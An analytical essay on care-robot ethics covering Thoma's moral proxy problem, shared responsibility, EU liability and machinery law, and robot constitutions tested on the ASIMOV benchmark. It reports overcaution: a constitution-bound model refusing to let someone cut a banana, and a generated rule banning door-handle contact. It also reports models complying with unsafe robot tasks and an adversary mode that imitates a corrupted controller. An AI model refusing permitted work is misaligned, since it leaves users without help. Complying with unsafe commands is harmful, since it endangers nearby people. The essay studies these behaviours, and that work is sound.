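The form's main advantage is that designers have to write down their own interests next to the user's. Its worked example is less convincing. Millar gives little weight to the risk of another injury because Mia could hurt herself while drunk with or without C-bot. But she is asking the robot for drinks because she can barely move, so C-bot does add to the risk. A better argument is that the robot gives her back an ability she had before the fall, and with it the right to make unwise choices about how to use it.

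Millar also says that nobody has yet validated the tool in a design room and that a review's outcome can vary with local customs, so two competent teams might give Mia different limits. He wants ethicists to handle the hardest cases and to train engineers for common ones. Van Wynsberghe and a colleague had argued earlier that engineers with minimal training could not do this work.

### One rescue and a hundred rescues

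Mia wants one drink from one robot, but C-bot's designers are setting a limit for everyone who rents the model. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Johanna Thoma (2022) uses the term "moral proxy problem" for the question of whom a machine should act for. She distinguishes between low-level and high-level agents. Low-level agents are the individuals who would otherwise have faced the single choice, such as a user or a nurse. High-level agents, such as a manufacturer or a regulator, can set the choices of many machines at once.

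If both would want the machine to do the same thing, a designer could ignore the difference. Thoma argues that they often would not, because they have reason to treat risk differently. In her main example, an automated rescue centre has one team and two accidents. At one accident, the team will save one person for certain. At the other, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Everything else is equal. The expected number of lives saved is the number saved in each outcome multiplied by its probability, added up:

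Certain rescue: 1 × 1 = 1

Gamble: (0.5 × 3) + (0.5 × 0) = 1.5

A risk-neutral agent considers only expected value, so it chooses the gamble. It would do so even if the chance of saving three people were only 34%, since 0.34 × 3 is 1.02. Thoma believes that many human coordinators, even with time to think, would save the one person for certain, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. They would be risk averse, meaning they would accept a lower expected result to avoid the possibility of a very bad one.

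Economists often explain risk aversion by saying that each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before. Someone may sensibly prefer £100 for certain to a 50% chance of £300, because the first £100 matters more to them than the next £200. In the rescue, the third life is worth as much as the first, so this explanation does not work, and the coordinator is cautious about value itself.

The standard way of designing AI systems does not allow for this kind of caution. Designers write an objective function, which scores how well each outcome meets the system's goals, and then program or train the system to maximise the expected score. Whatever the goals are, a system that did this perfectly would be risk neutral about achieving them.

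Now suppose someone has to decide 100 of these rescues at once, with the same choice each time and independent outcomes. Always choosing the certain rescue saves exactly 100 people. Always gambling saves 150 on average, and saves fewer than 100 only if it succeeds 33 times or fewer. Thoma puts the chance of that at under 0.5%, and an exact calculation gives about 0.04%. At this scale, always choosing the certain rescue almost guarantees more deaths than always gambling.

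The same thing happens with small risks of causing harm. In another of Thoma's examples, a self-driving car has a 0.3% chance of killing a stumbling pedestrian if it stays in its lane, and a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car if it changes lanes. A driver might stay in the lane to avoid any risk of killing two people. Over 100,000 such cases, staying would kill 300 people on average and changing lanes would kill 200.

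A robot acting for an individual coordinator or driver may be risk averse, because that person will probably never face such a choice again. A manufacturer or regulator is deciding all the cases together, so a robot acting for either one should be risk neutral.

The number of cases this takes depends on how much better the gamble is. In the version with a 34% chance, gambling 100 times still has about a 46% chance of saving fewer people than the certain option, and it would take more than 30,000 rescues to bring that chance below 0.5%. A regulator might oversee that many rescues, but a company with a few dozen robots in care homes probably does not, so it cannot always rely on large numbers to justify a gamble.

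The assumption that outcomes are independent is also doubtful for a fleet of robots, because they may all run the same software. If the software estimates a 50% chance of success when the true figure is 20%, it makes that mistake in every rescue. The gamble then saves 60 people on average instead of 150, and repeating the gamble does not bring the average closer to 150. Manufacturers therefore have a good reason to be cautious about their robots' estimates, even if they should be neutral about risk.

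Each answer to the proxy problem has drawbacks. If the robots act for low-level agents, the overall results will almost certainly be worse than they could have been. Regulators will have to accept that, and designers will have to disregard consequences they can foresee. If the robots act for high-level agents, they will sometimes save nobody when they could certainly have saved someone. The people who deployed them, who may have been standing nearby, will have to live with a choice they would not have made. Companies and governments will also gain control over decisions that used to belong to individuals.

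Thoma does not say which drawback is worse, but she points out that designers who follow the standard approach have sided with the high-level agents, usually without discussing it. In the care home corridor, offering the woman at the rail an arm is fairly sure to do some good, while going to the caller may do a great deal of good or none. A nurse could reasonably help the woman, but a manufacturer considering thousands of similar situations might find that unanswered calls do more harm in total, and program the robot to leave her and go to the caller.

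### Settings that users can change

One way to keep decisions at the low level is to let users adjust the robot's ethics settings to match their own moral views. Supporters usually argue that compulsory settings are paternalistic. Thoma notes that this argument assumes the choice was the user's to make. Decisions about Mia's drinking are arguably hers, but it is much less clear that a resident should decide which of her neighbours gets help.

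The argument from neutrality is stronger. Reasonable people disagree about how to trade one good against another, and many political philosophers think that governments and powerful companies should not impose one side's answer. They can avoid this by leaving some decisions to individuals. Since reasonable people also disagree about risk, a robot designed this way would need to let individuals set its attitude to risk as well. Thoma suggests that designers who cannot offer this setting could use the most cautious attitude a reasonable person might hold, which is an attractive rule for anyone taking risks on a stranger's behalf.

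Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, writing about self-driving cars, object that individual choice can leave everyone worse off. Each owner may pick a selfish setting, even though all would prefer that everyone pick a more altruistic one. The same could happen in a care home where every resident has her own robot and can choose whether it stops work to help someone else who has fallen. Each resident does best if her own robot keeps working and all the others stop to help. If they all choose this way, no robot stops, and anyone who falls has to wait for the nurse. The residents would therefore have good reason to accept a compulsory setting.

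Thoma accepts this argument but shows that it does not cover her rescue case. One centre's choice there has no effect on anybody else's chances, so a compulsory setting overrules the cautious without solving a problem of cooperation. The argument from collective action therefore supports a rule that robots must stop for people who fall, but not a compulsory attitude to risk.

For service robots, the two arguments mostly apply to different settings. Neutrality is a good reason to let people adjust what mainly affects themselves, such as drinks, reminders and how often the robot starts a conversation, but a poor reason to let them adjust who gets help first. That choice affects other people, and users who want different things from a shared robot need some way to resolve the disagreement. Some settings fall in between. Drinks mainly affect the person drinking, for example, but if Mia gets drunk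 and falls, a paramedic will have to lift her.

### People who are nobody's principal

Whichever principal the designers choose, the robot will affect other people too. If it acts for the resident who ordered the soup, it does not act for the woman at the rail or a visitor walking past. Millar would count them as "moral users", his term for everyone whose moral situation a technology changes, whether or not they operate it. A heart patient's partner, for example, is a moral user of the patient's defibrillator. Millar's form lists such people as stakeholders and recommends consulting them. But it is built around one user's experience, so designers who fill it in for the soup delivery could easily mention the woman at the rail only as an obstacle.

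Thoma's two levels include only people who make decisions, so they leave out a similar group, the accident victims. Suppose there are four victims, one at the accident with the certain rescue and three at the other, and we ask them beforehand which rescue they would choose, when none knows which accident they will be in. The certain rescue gives each person a 1 in 4 chance of survival. The gamble gives each a 3 in 8 chance, because three of the four will be at that accident and the rescue there works half the time. They would all choose the gamble, even for a single rescue.

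This argument for risk neutrality does not need a hundred repetitions, but it only works if everyone is equally likely to end up in each position, and people in a care home are not. If a resident with dementia calls out many times a day, usually for nothing serious, the expected benefit of answering her will be low every time. The robot will therefore keep going to somebody else, even when she is lying on the floor.

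Thoma mentions a related weakness of expected utility before setting it aside. If one of two people must suffer the same harm, choosing the victim outright and tossing a fair coin have the same expected utility, although the coin seems fairer. The problem is worse for a robot that serves the same thirty people every day, because a small difference in their scores could put one of them last all year. Designers can partly correct this by having the robot record who has waited and give those people more weight.

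Choosing a principal settles whose priorities the robot carries out, but it doesn't permit anyone to neglect residents and visitors who aren't principals, because they can also have claims on the people behind the robot. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, argues that anyone who delegates a task to an autonomous system takes on a duty of care towards the people it puts at risk. Developers have this duty even though they will never meet those people.

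### Who answers for what the proxy does

Many writers hold that designers, manufacturers and users share responsibility for what a machine does. Thoma objects that people who will be held responsible for a choice can fairly ask that it be justifiable from their own perspective. It seems unfair to blame designers for the additional deaths across a fleet of risk-averse robots, or to blame a user when a risk-neutral robot takes a gamble that saves nobody. A robot can follow only one policy, so it cannot satisfy both designers and users.

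Luck makes it even harder to blame individual users. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin point out that whether a car gets into a dangerous situation is partly chance, so two owners may behave identically and only one of their cars kills somebody. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would hold all users of that type of car responsible as a group. Thoma adds that holding the manufacturer responsible would also avoid the unfairness of blaming only the unlucky owner.

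Porter defends shared responsibility, and sets one example in a care home. David, the manager, has introduced robots that help residents stand up, adapting their pressure and speed to each person. One day a resident, Tom, expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside. For no discernible reason, this combination makes the robot pull too hard and fast, and it wrenches his shoulders and wrists. Nobody foresaw this, was obviously careless, or was controlling the robot at that moment, which is why some philosophers say such cases leave a "responsibility gap".

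Porter closes the gap by treating the use of the robot as delegation. Anyone who delegates a task gives up control over exactly how it is done, so they cannot use that lack of control as an excuse. She divides the decision to delegate into three levels: someone hands the task over on the spot, regulators approve the robot for that kind of work, and developers "bind" it by setting its goals and limits and choosing its training data. Under her tracing principle, the consequences are as attributable to all these people as if they had acted themselves.

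Porter holds the people behind the robot responsible because they authorised it to act in a human's place. Merely starting something would not be enough. A person who organises a cricket match, for example, is not responsible when the ball knocks out a fielder. In Porter's terms, the robot is a proxy with two principals, because it does the job of somebody in the room but makes its choices in the way its developers arranged.

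Attributing a harm to people in Porter's sense means that others may ask them to justify their part in it. They are also to blame if they were negligent, if they left moral values such as fairness out of their assessment of the risk, or if the purpose of using the machine did not justify the risk. Under Porter's strict standard, a woman who sends for her self-driving car because she enjoys the ride to the supermarket may be to blame for an injury it causes, even if she was not careless. David has a better defence, because his robots help the residents and spare the staff heavy lifting.

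Porter's account answers part of Thoma's objection. David has to justify giving the task to a robot, while the developers have to justify how the robot lifts people, so neither has to defend a decision from the other's position. But whether they are to blame depends on whether the risk was justified, and the answer may change if one considers every lift by every robot of that type rather than Tom's injury alone. Shared responsibility therefore seems workable for deciding who must give an explanation, but less helpful for deciding whether that explanation is good enough.

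People may also have to answer for actions they would never have taken themselves. Sweeney (2023), in *Avatars as Proxies*, raises this worry about digital avatars that act for people online. Suppose someone tells a proxy exactly how to vote at a council meeting, and the chosen candidate then withdraws. The proxy has to abstain or pick another candidate without knowing what the person would want, a problem Sweeney calls an epistemic gap. A human proxy would use common sense or perhaps ask the person's friends and relatives, but software may choose badly, and the vote still counts as the person's own. Having the proxy do nothing doesn't remove the risk, because people can also be liable for what they fail to do.

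The worry applies to some people around a service robot more than others. On Sweeney's account, a person is responsible for a proxy that both represents them and acts in their place. Someone who keeps your place in a queue acts for you but does not represent you, so you are not responsible for what they do. The robot acts for the resident who ordered the soup in much the same way, and hardly anyone would blame her if it ran over a visitor's foot.

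Staff are more exposed. Sweeney warns that employers might link avatars to individual employees so that there is somebody to blame when things go wrong. A care home could do the same by putting one night nurse in charge of six robots whose priorities she cannot change. In Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, the physician Adam Schiavi warns of the opposite evasion, "responsibility laundering", in which people blame the machine. He proposes that every AI agent should have a publicly named "human-of-record", who authorised what it may do and remains answerable for it, and that others should be able to trace each action back to that person. He insists that this person must have real authority, without which his proposal would produce the scapegoats that Sweeney fears. In a care home, the named person should therefore be whoever chose the robot's priorities, who will rarely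 be the nurse on duty.

### Liability in European law

European product law makes the manufacturer the main target for claims over a defective robot, whoever its principal is. The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), will apply to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May 2026 from 9 December. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, so two identical robots could come under different rules if one reached the market in November 2026 and the other in January 2027.

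DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* (2024) notes that the new directive explicitly counts software as a product and that its recitals treat developers of AI systems as manufacturers. Any person who suffers damage can claim, so the woman at the rail has the same right to compensation as whoever bought the robot. She must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that a person has a right to expect. When courts judge this, they must consider the needs of the intended users and any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold.

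Someone like Tom could find it very hard to prove a defect in a learning machine, and the European Union has made it easier. Courts will presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the robot breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. They will also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless the country has removed this defence.

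A manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person, and a nurse's mistake does not reduce that liability. The injured person's own fault can reduce it, which might matter to Mia. Care homes and nurses are not liable under the directive merely for using a robot, although national negligence rules still apply to them. A business that substantially modifies a robot outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service counts as a manufacturer. Adjusting an ethics setting that the manufacturer provided and considered in its risk assessment would presumably not count, so companies cannot expect to pass their liability on to users by giving them more settings.

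The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. It does not cover a cold lunch or Mia's frustration at being refused a drink. A manufacturer may have to pay if its robot serves someone too much alcohol and she falls, but will usually owe nothing under these rules if the robot overrules her. This gives companies a financial reason to make their robots paternalistic, and designers who want to respect users' choices will have to resist it.

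The rules don't settle Thoma's problem either. If the robot goes to the caller and the woman at the rail falls, a court will have to decide what safety she had a right to expect. It could consider only her situation, or accept that the robot's policy prevents more injuries overall. The text allows judges to consider all the circumstances, but no court has yet had to apply it to a robot that chose between two people.

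Claimants will also depend on national law, because each member state has to write the directive into its own. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer 2026. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Some differences between national laws will remain after the deadline. Finland, for example, will continue to deny manufacturers the defence that a defect was undiscoverable, while Germany will mostly keep it.

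A separate law, the Machinery Regulation, sets the safety requirements that machines must meet before sale. It takes effect on 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive (EUROGIP, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026). Manufacturers will need an outside body to assess any safety component that uses machine learning to change its own behaviour, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*.

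The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, also changed how AI in machinery will be regulated. Manufacturers would otherwise have had to follow both the machinery rules and the AI Act's full rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these should apply by 2 August 2028, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* sets out. Until then, the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements will apply to robots that count as machinery.

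These requirements affect liability, because a court will presume that a product is defective if it breaches a relevant one. They also provide for a human supervisor of autonomous mobile machines. CEMA, the farm machinery association, explains in *The new machinery regulation is published* that the machine must send the supervisor information and alerts, and that the supervisor can stop it, restart it or bring it to a safe position. In a care home, the supervisor will often be the nurse on duty, who will be able to stop the robot on its way to the caller but not change the priorities that sent it there.

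## Writing prohibitions and finding where they fail

A supervisor can stop a robot only if she notices the danger in time, so designers also build in limits that apply when nobody is watching. The simplest kind is a prohibition list, which names actions the robot must never take, such as squeezing its gripper beyond a set force. Prohibitions deal with some hazards better than moral reasoning would, but they fail with others, and making the list longer often doesn't help.

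### Limits on speed, force and stopping

The Machinery Regulation sets general safety requirements, and technical standards turn them into specific requirements an engineer can check. The main standard for service robots is ISO 13482, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The first edition, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), covers personal care robots. A draft of the second, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), widened the scope to service robots in personal and professional use but excluded medical devices, toys and anything faster than 20 km/h. By mid-2026 ISO had a final draft in the approval phase, and the 2014 edition was to remain current until the draft passed.

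The 2024 draft defines a hazardous speed as the speed of any point on the robot that creates an unacceptable risk, and defines hazardous force in the same way. Neither definition contains a number, because an arm speed that is harmless when the padded gripper is empty may be dangerous when it holds a bowl of soup. Once engineers set limits for a particular robot and use, the control system has to enforce them. The draft has separate requirements for stopping, braking, speed, force, stability and where the robot may move.

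Braking shows why engineers like such limits. A robot's stopping distance is the distance it covers before the brakes act, plus the distance it covers while slowing down:

Stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

Suppose the robot travels at 0.8 metres per second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and slows by 1 metre per second every second. It stops in 0.16 + 0.32 = 0.48 metres. If it slows by only 0.4 metres per second every second to avoid spilling soup, it needs 0.96 metres. An engineer can check both figures with a tape measure, and the draft includes an example. In operation, the robot only has to compare two numbers, which takes a tiny fraction of a second and needs no network connection. Staff can also learn what the robot will do, because it does the same thing every time.

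Even these limits depend on knowing what hurts people, and a force that only bruises a factory worker might break a resident's wrist. According to the 2014 edition, no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury from collisions existed at the time. The 2024 draft refers designers to an older standard on how fast parts of the body approach a machine, but includes an instruction to consider whether its figures suit elderly people and children.

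Fixed rules can protect more than people's bodies if the robot's job is narrow enough. *LADYBIRD* (Bendel, 2017) describes a design for a robot vacuum cleaner that spares ladybirds. The robot checks whether something is in its path, whether it is an animal and how big it is. A cat is too large to be sucked up, so the rule doesn't apply to it, but the robot stops for a ladybird. It combines colour, pattern and image recognition because a piece of pizza can also be red with spots. Bendel admits that the moral assumptions are crude and suggests that owners who disagree with them could buy a different model.

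The ladybird rule is easy to write because the robot does only one dangerous thing, and stopping it leaves, at worst, a dusty floor. A care robot does many things, and people may depend on it to keep going. Critics of prohibition lists make four claims about robots like this: rules conflict, the same motion can be safe or harmful depending on context, a list of forbidden acts gives no way to choose among permitted ones, and a physical robot has no neutral option. Some of these claims are stronger than others, and they need different remedies.

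### Rules conflict

A robot can obey pure prohibitions such as "never scald anyone", "never enter a private bathroom" and "never exceed walking pace" all at once by doing nothing. Conflicts start when the list includes a duty to act. Asimov's First Law includes one, since it also forbids harm through inaction. A care home's list probably would too, because a rule like "never leave a fallen resident alone" is worded as a prohibition but requires the robot to stay and act.

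The usual remedy for conflicting rules is to rank them. Asimov's Second Law requires a robot to obey orders unless they conflict with the First Law, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. His story "Runaround" (1942) shows how this can go wrong. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) retell it in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* to introduce their own rules for robots, but they leave out that the laws vary in strength, which causes the trouble in the story.

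In the story, two men on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool. One of them gives the order casually, so the Second Law pulls on Speedy only weakly. Speedy is also very expensive, so its makers have strengthened its Third Law. Something near the pool can damage Speedy, so it advances until the danger outweighs the order, then retreats until the order outweighs the danger. It ends up babbling Gilbert and Sullivan and circling the pool at the distance where the two pulls balance.

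Made-up numbers show how the balance works. Suppose the order has a constant strength of 4 and the pull away from danger is 12 ÷ (distance + 1), with distance in hundreds of metres. The two are equal 200 metres from the pool, so Speedy circles there. An order with a strength of 8 would bring it to 50 metres, which is no more useful. Only an order stronger than 12 would get it to the pool. The men first try increasing the danger, but this only moves the balance point. Then one of them walks out into the lethal heat, and the First Law overrides the other pulls.

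A strict ranking would have prevented this deadlock. The Second Law outranks the Third, so Speedy would have gone straight to the pool and perhaps destroyed itself on a casual errand. Its makers varied the laws' strengths to avoid that kind of waste, which made the deadlock possible.

Something similar could happen in the care home corridor. The reason to help the woman at the rail stays the same as the robot approaches, but the risk of scalding her rises with every step. A robot that weighed one against the other could get stuck two metres away, still holding the bowl of soup, without breaking any prohibition or helping anyone. A programmer could make it commit to one option after a few seconds, or add the option of putting the soup down, but neither fix is a prohibition.

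Conflict between rules is therefore a good objection to a list that includes duties to act but has no procedure for settling clashes. Ranking the rules settles many clashes, but it sometimes sacrifices a lot to keep a rule that hardly matters in the case at hand.

### The same motion can be safe or harmful

Sermanet and colleagues give the example of a robot that picks up a chainsaw to cut the leg off a table. This is fine for a construction robot doing demolition, but not for a robot butler clearing dinner. Less dramatic cases come up all day in a care home. Taking a resident's arm may steady her or pull her over, depending on which way she is leaning.

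Designers can make a rule fit more cases by writing the context into it, but each condition they add is something else the robot can get wrong. One rule that Sermanet and colleagues generated by computer forbids the robot to point a running chainsaw at any living being. To follow it, the robot must detect whether the saw is running, what is alive and where the blade is pointing. A robot can keep to a speed limit using only sensors in its wheels, but to obey a ban on carrying hot liquid towards unsteady people, it must recognise unsteadiness, perhaps from behind and in poor light.

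Current models handle some of these cases badly. *LEASH* (2026) describes tests in which AI models controlled a physical robot near people. The tasks included moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing someone a small knife. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon never completed either task safely. They were more cautious than in simulation, where the two OpenAI models rarely declined such tasks, so recklessness alone does not explain the failures. A flat ban on moving blades near people would be safer for now, but it would also prevent a robot from bringing a dinner knife to someone who cannot walk to the kitchen drawer.

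The objection from context is strong, but part of it concerns perception rather than ethics. If a robot cannot tell that someone is unsteady, weighing its duties carefully won't help her either. A crude rule that covers everybody, such as always moving at walking pace when carrying hot food, may then be the best available.

### A list leaves the choice open

In the corridor, a ban on carrying hot liquid towards someone unsteady still leaves the robot with several permitted options, and the list of prohibitions doesn't rank them.

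The designers could keep adding rules until only one action remained in every situation. If ten yes-or-no facts matter, such as whether the soup is hot and whether the caller has called before, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. With twenty facts, there are more than a million. Many combinations could share a rule, but the designers would still have to decide what the robot should do in each, which amounts to writing a complete plan of action.

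In *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home*, Paster, Rogers and colleagues (2023) call Asimov's laws impractical and argue that a service robot cannot be truly ethical unless it explicitly deliberates about the consequences of its actions. There is no good reply to this claim, but it is an objection only to using a list of prohibitions alone. A robot can use the list to rule out some actions and then weigh the rest.

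### Stopping is also an action

When a chatbot refuses a request, the world usually stays as it was, but a robot is part of a scene that keeps changing. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in AI systems with bodies, points out that a single action can change the risks immediately. Even stopping can be hazardous, because the robot is still a heavy object in a corridor and may be holding something.

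An international standard on electrical equipment, to which the 2024 draft refers, distinguishes three ways to stop a machine. It can cut the power to its motors immediately, brake under control and then cut the power, or brake under control and keep the power on. The choice may make little difference to a slow robot on wheels, but an arm without brakes may drop a bowl if its motors lose power. The draft has clauses on power failure, instability while carrying loads and moving a robot in an emergency, so its drafters evidently did not regard a stationary robot as automatically safe.

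A two-legged robot can fall over if it loses power. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026) reports a talk by Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at a US automation trade association. She explained that some robots stay upright with the power off, while others must constantly control their balance. An ISO committee is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must constantly balance. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it and hope to publish it around May 2028. The standard is for industrial robots, although companies are already selling two-legged robots for homes.

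Machines that each stop out of caution can together cause trouble. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights, and some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo explained that its cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop but sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm this, and that so many requests came in at once that replies were slow. Several delivery robots in a care home could similarly block a corridor during a fire alarm, when everyone needs it.

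Stopping can still be a good default. In a wide corridor, a wheeled robot with an empty tray does almost no harm by standing still. Designers can also make stopping safer by marking places where the robot may wait, or by having a humanoid crouch before it powers down. Stopping then becomes a planned fallback, which someone has to choose for each situation and test.

Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that one of Google DeepMind's latest robot models halts a humanoid when someone is nearby and lets it resume only once the area is clear. That suits a workshop, but in a care home someone is nearly always nearby, so a robot that followed the rule strictly would get very little done. In *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, Google DeepMind also warns that this kind of stopping is not a guaranteed safety-rated system. The company combines it with other physical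 and operational safeguards because, it says, no single layer is a perfect barrier.

The lack of a neutral option also makes conflicts between rules worse because, as Scheutz argued, a robot forbidden to do nothing can run out of permitted actions.

### Robot constitutions

Roboticists used to dismiss Asimov's laws partly because nobody could program a rule written in English. Large language models have removed that obstacle. A designer can now write a robot constitution, a set of rules for safe behaviour in ordinary language, and simply put it in front of each request to the AI model that controls or supervises the robot. Robot constitutions are the most serious attempt so far to write prohibitions that take account of context.

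Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared 339 variants of such rules in March 2025. To test the rules, they built a set of questions called the ASIMOV benchmark. They began with still images from videos that robots, and people wearing head-mounted cameras, had recorded in ordinary homes and offices. An AI model proposed a change that would make each scene riskier, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made the change. The first model then described several situations that the new picture might show and, for each, wrote instructions that would lead to good, neutral or bad results.

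Other questions came from US hospital reports of injuries in 2023. The researchers had a model reimagine these accidents from the injured person's point of view, for example as a man slicing carrots who might forget to use the guard. They also included dilemmas, some based on science fiction. The full collection contains nearly three million instructions, but the evaluation set has 2,273, with 1,140 human labels for whether an action is desirable. A model's alignment score is the percentage of its yes-or-no answers that match people's.

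The process that produced the pictures also produced rules to prevent each bad result. The researchers assembled these into constitutions in several ways. In the most successful, they went through a long list of rules and added one only if the constitution did not already cover it and adding it created no ethical conflict.

A model then amends the rules by inventing a situation in which following a rule would go wrong, writing an amendment to deal with it, and repeating the process. For Asimov's First Law, the model invented an operation that would save a patient's life. A robot that may not injure a human being could not make the incision, so the amendment requires it to minimise harm instead.

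The researchers scored each constitution in two modes. In the normal mode, the model simply answered the questions. In the adversary mode, they told it to reverse its ideas of good and bad but still to follow its constitution strictly, which imitates a robot whose main model someone has corrupted. These are some of the scores of Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Rules given to the model | Normal | Adversary | Average |
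|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| The Three Laws after ten rounds of amendment | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same 32 rules after five rounds | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 generated rules after ten rounds | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The best constitution raises the average by nearly 26 points, but more than nine-tenths of this gain comes from the adversary mode, and the gain in the normal mode is only about four points. The comparison is also unfair to the model without rules, as Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge. They asked that model whether an instruction was desirable, but asked the models with constitutions whether the instruction violated the constitution. An order to reverse good and bad directly affects the first question but not the second. The results are decent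 evidence that written rules help when a model has been corrupted, but show only a small benefit when it is working properly. The constitution "Do no harm" scored 86.3% in the normal mode, presumably more because of what the model had already learned than because of those three words.

Amendment improved the generated rules but made Asimov's laws worse. The researchers say amending rules can help or hurt, so someone has to test each amended version before using it.

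They also compared general rules with specific ones. A short constitution that told the model to act as a good person would act scored 88.8% in the normal mode, slightly more than the overall winner, but only 61.3% in the adversary mode. A model has to know what goodness is to follow such a constitution, so the constitution fails when someone corrupts that knowledge. A rule such as "Do not exit the fenced area" doesn't depend on that knowledge and should still work. Longer constitutions did tend to perform better in the adversary mode.

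This is weaker evidence for specific rules than it looks, because the amendments made rules longer and more general at the same time. The winning constitution also has almost 300,000 characters, roughly as many as a short novel. That length slows the robot's answers and would put off any care home manager who wanted to check it. A constitution with 32 rules and about 12,500 characters averaged 82.3%, which seems a much better trade-off.

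In a live demonstration, a model refused to let someone cut a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. Another generated rule required the robot to avoid touching door handles without adult supervision. Sermanet and colleagues think that a hospital might want this rule, and that each place should edit its own constitution. They conclude that no constitution can be perfect, and that a robot needs common sense to interpret its rules.

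The benchmark mostly tests whether a model can recognise a bad instruction. A robot with a perfect score could still be unable to choose between helping the woman at the rail and going to the caller, because neither action is bad.

### Newer tests of rule-following

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second version of the benchmark, which added videos and tests of physical limits. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury in written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. They were worse at judging how an action would affect the danger, with a top score of 74%. Accuracy at recognising risks was lower with videos than with text, by 27 points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 points for GPT-5.

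The test of physical limits is the most relevant to prohibition lists. The researchers gave each model a rule about its own body, for instance that it could not lift anything over 20 kilograms, then showed it a picture and asked it to point to the objects it could safely lift. The models broke the rules in 38.6% to 75% of cases, even though the rules were short and clear and no other duty competed with them. The models had to judge weight or shape from a picture, and often got it wrong. A robot with a force sensor in its arm could enforce the same weight limit far more reliably, so designers should build a limit into the hardware or control system wherever a sensor can measure the relevant quantity.

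Those models are now more than a year old. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2, released in July 2026, follows safety instructions better than its predecessor and other leading models. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced a further test, ASIMOV-Agentic, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe commands, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when unsure.

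A better model with a constitution still fails to refuse many unsafe tasks. Lin, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026), in *Refusals That Bend*, gave Gemini Robotics ER 2 a constitution and 1,121 tasks that an earlier research team had labelled unsafe. It refused 846 of them, or about 75%, counting cases where it did something safer instead. Some of the labels may be debatable, but a care home could not accept a force limit that worked three times out of four.

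### Whether better rules would be enough

The most fundamental objection to lists of rules comes from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy. In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), he argues that moral thought does not depend on general principles, a view called particularism. If he is right, responding to each of the failures described so far by writing a better rule would never be enough.

Dancy's main argument is that a fact can be a reason for an action in one case and no reason at all, or a reason against it, in another. If someone borrows a book from you, that is normally a reason for them to return it to you. If they find out that you stole it from a library, Dancy thinks they no longer have any reason to give it back to you, whereas on Ross's account they would still have that reason but a stronger one would outweigh it. In a care home, a resident's request for a second pudding is normally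 a reason to bring her one. It may be no reason if the man next to her is bullying her into asking so that he can eat it.

If Dancy is right, the problem extends beyond absolute prohibitions to Ross's duties. One of these duties can outweigh another, but each always counts in the same direction, and a robot that gave every request a fixed positive weight would misjudge the pudding case. But Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge reply in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that a principle can state the conditions under which a fact counts, such as "return what you borrow unless the lender stole it". To rule out principles altogether, Dancy would also need to show that the list of conditions never ends.

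Ten rounds of amendment expanded the 128 generated rules from about 12,500 characters to almost 300,000. This suggests that a list complete enough to satisfy a philosopher would be too long for anybody to check, but it doesn't prove it, since a language model can invent odd situations for as long as anyone asks it to.

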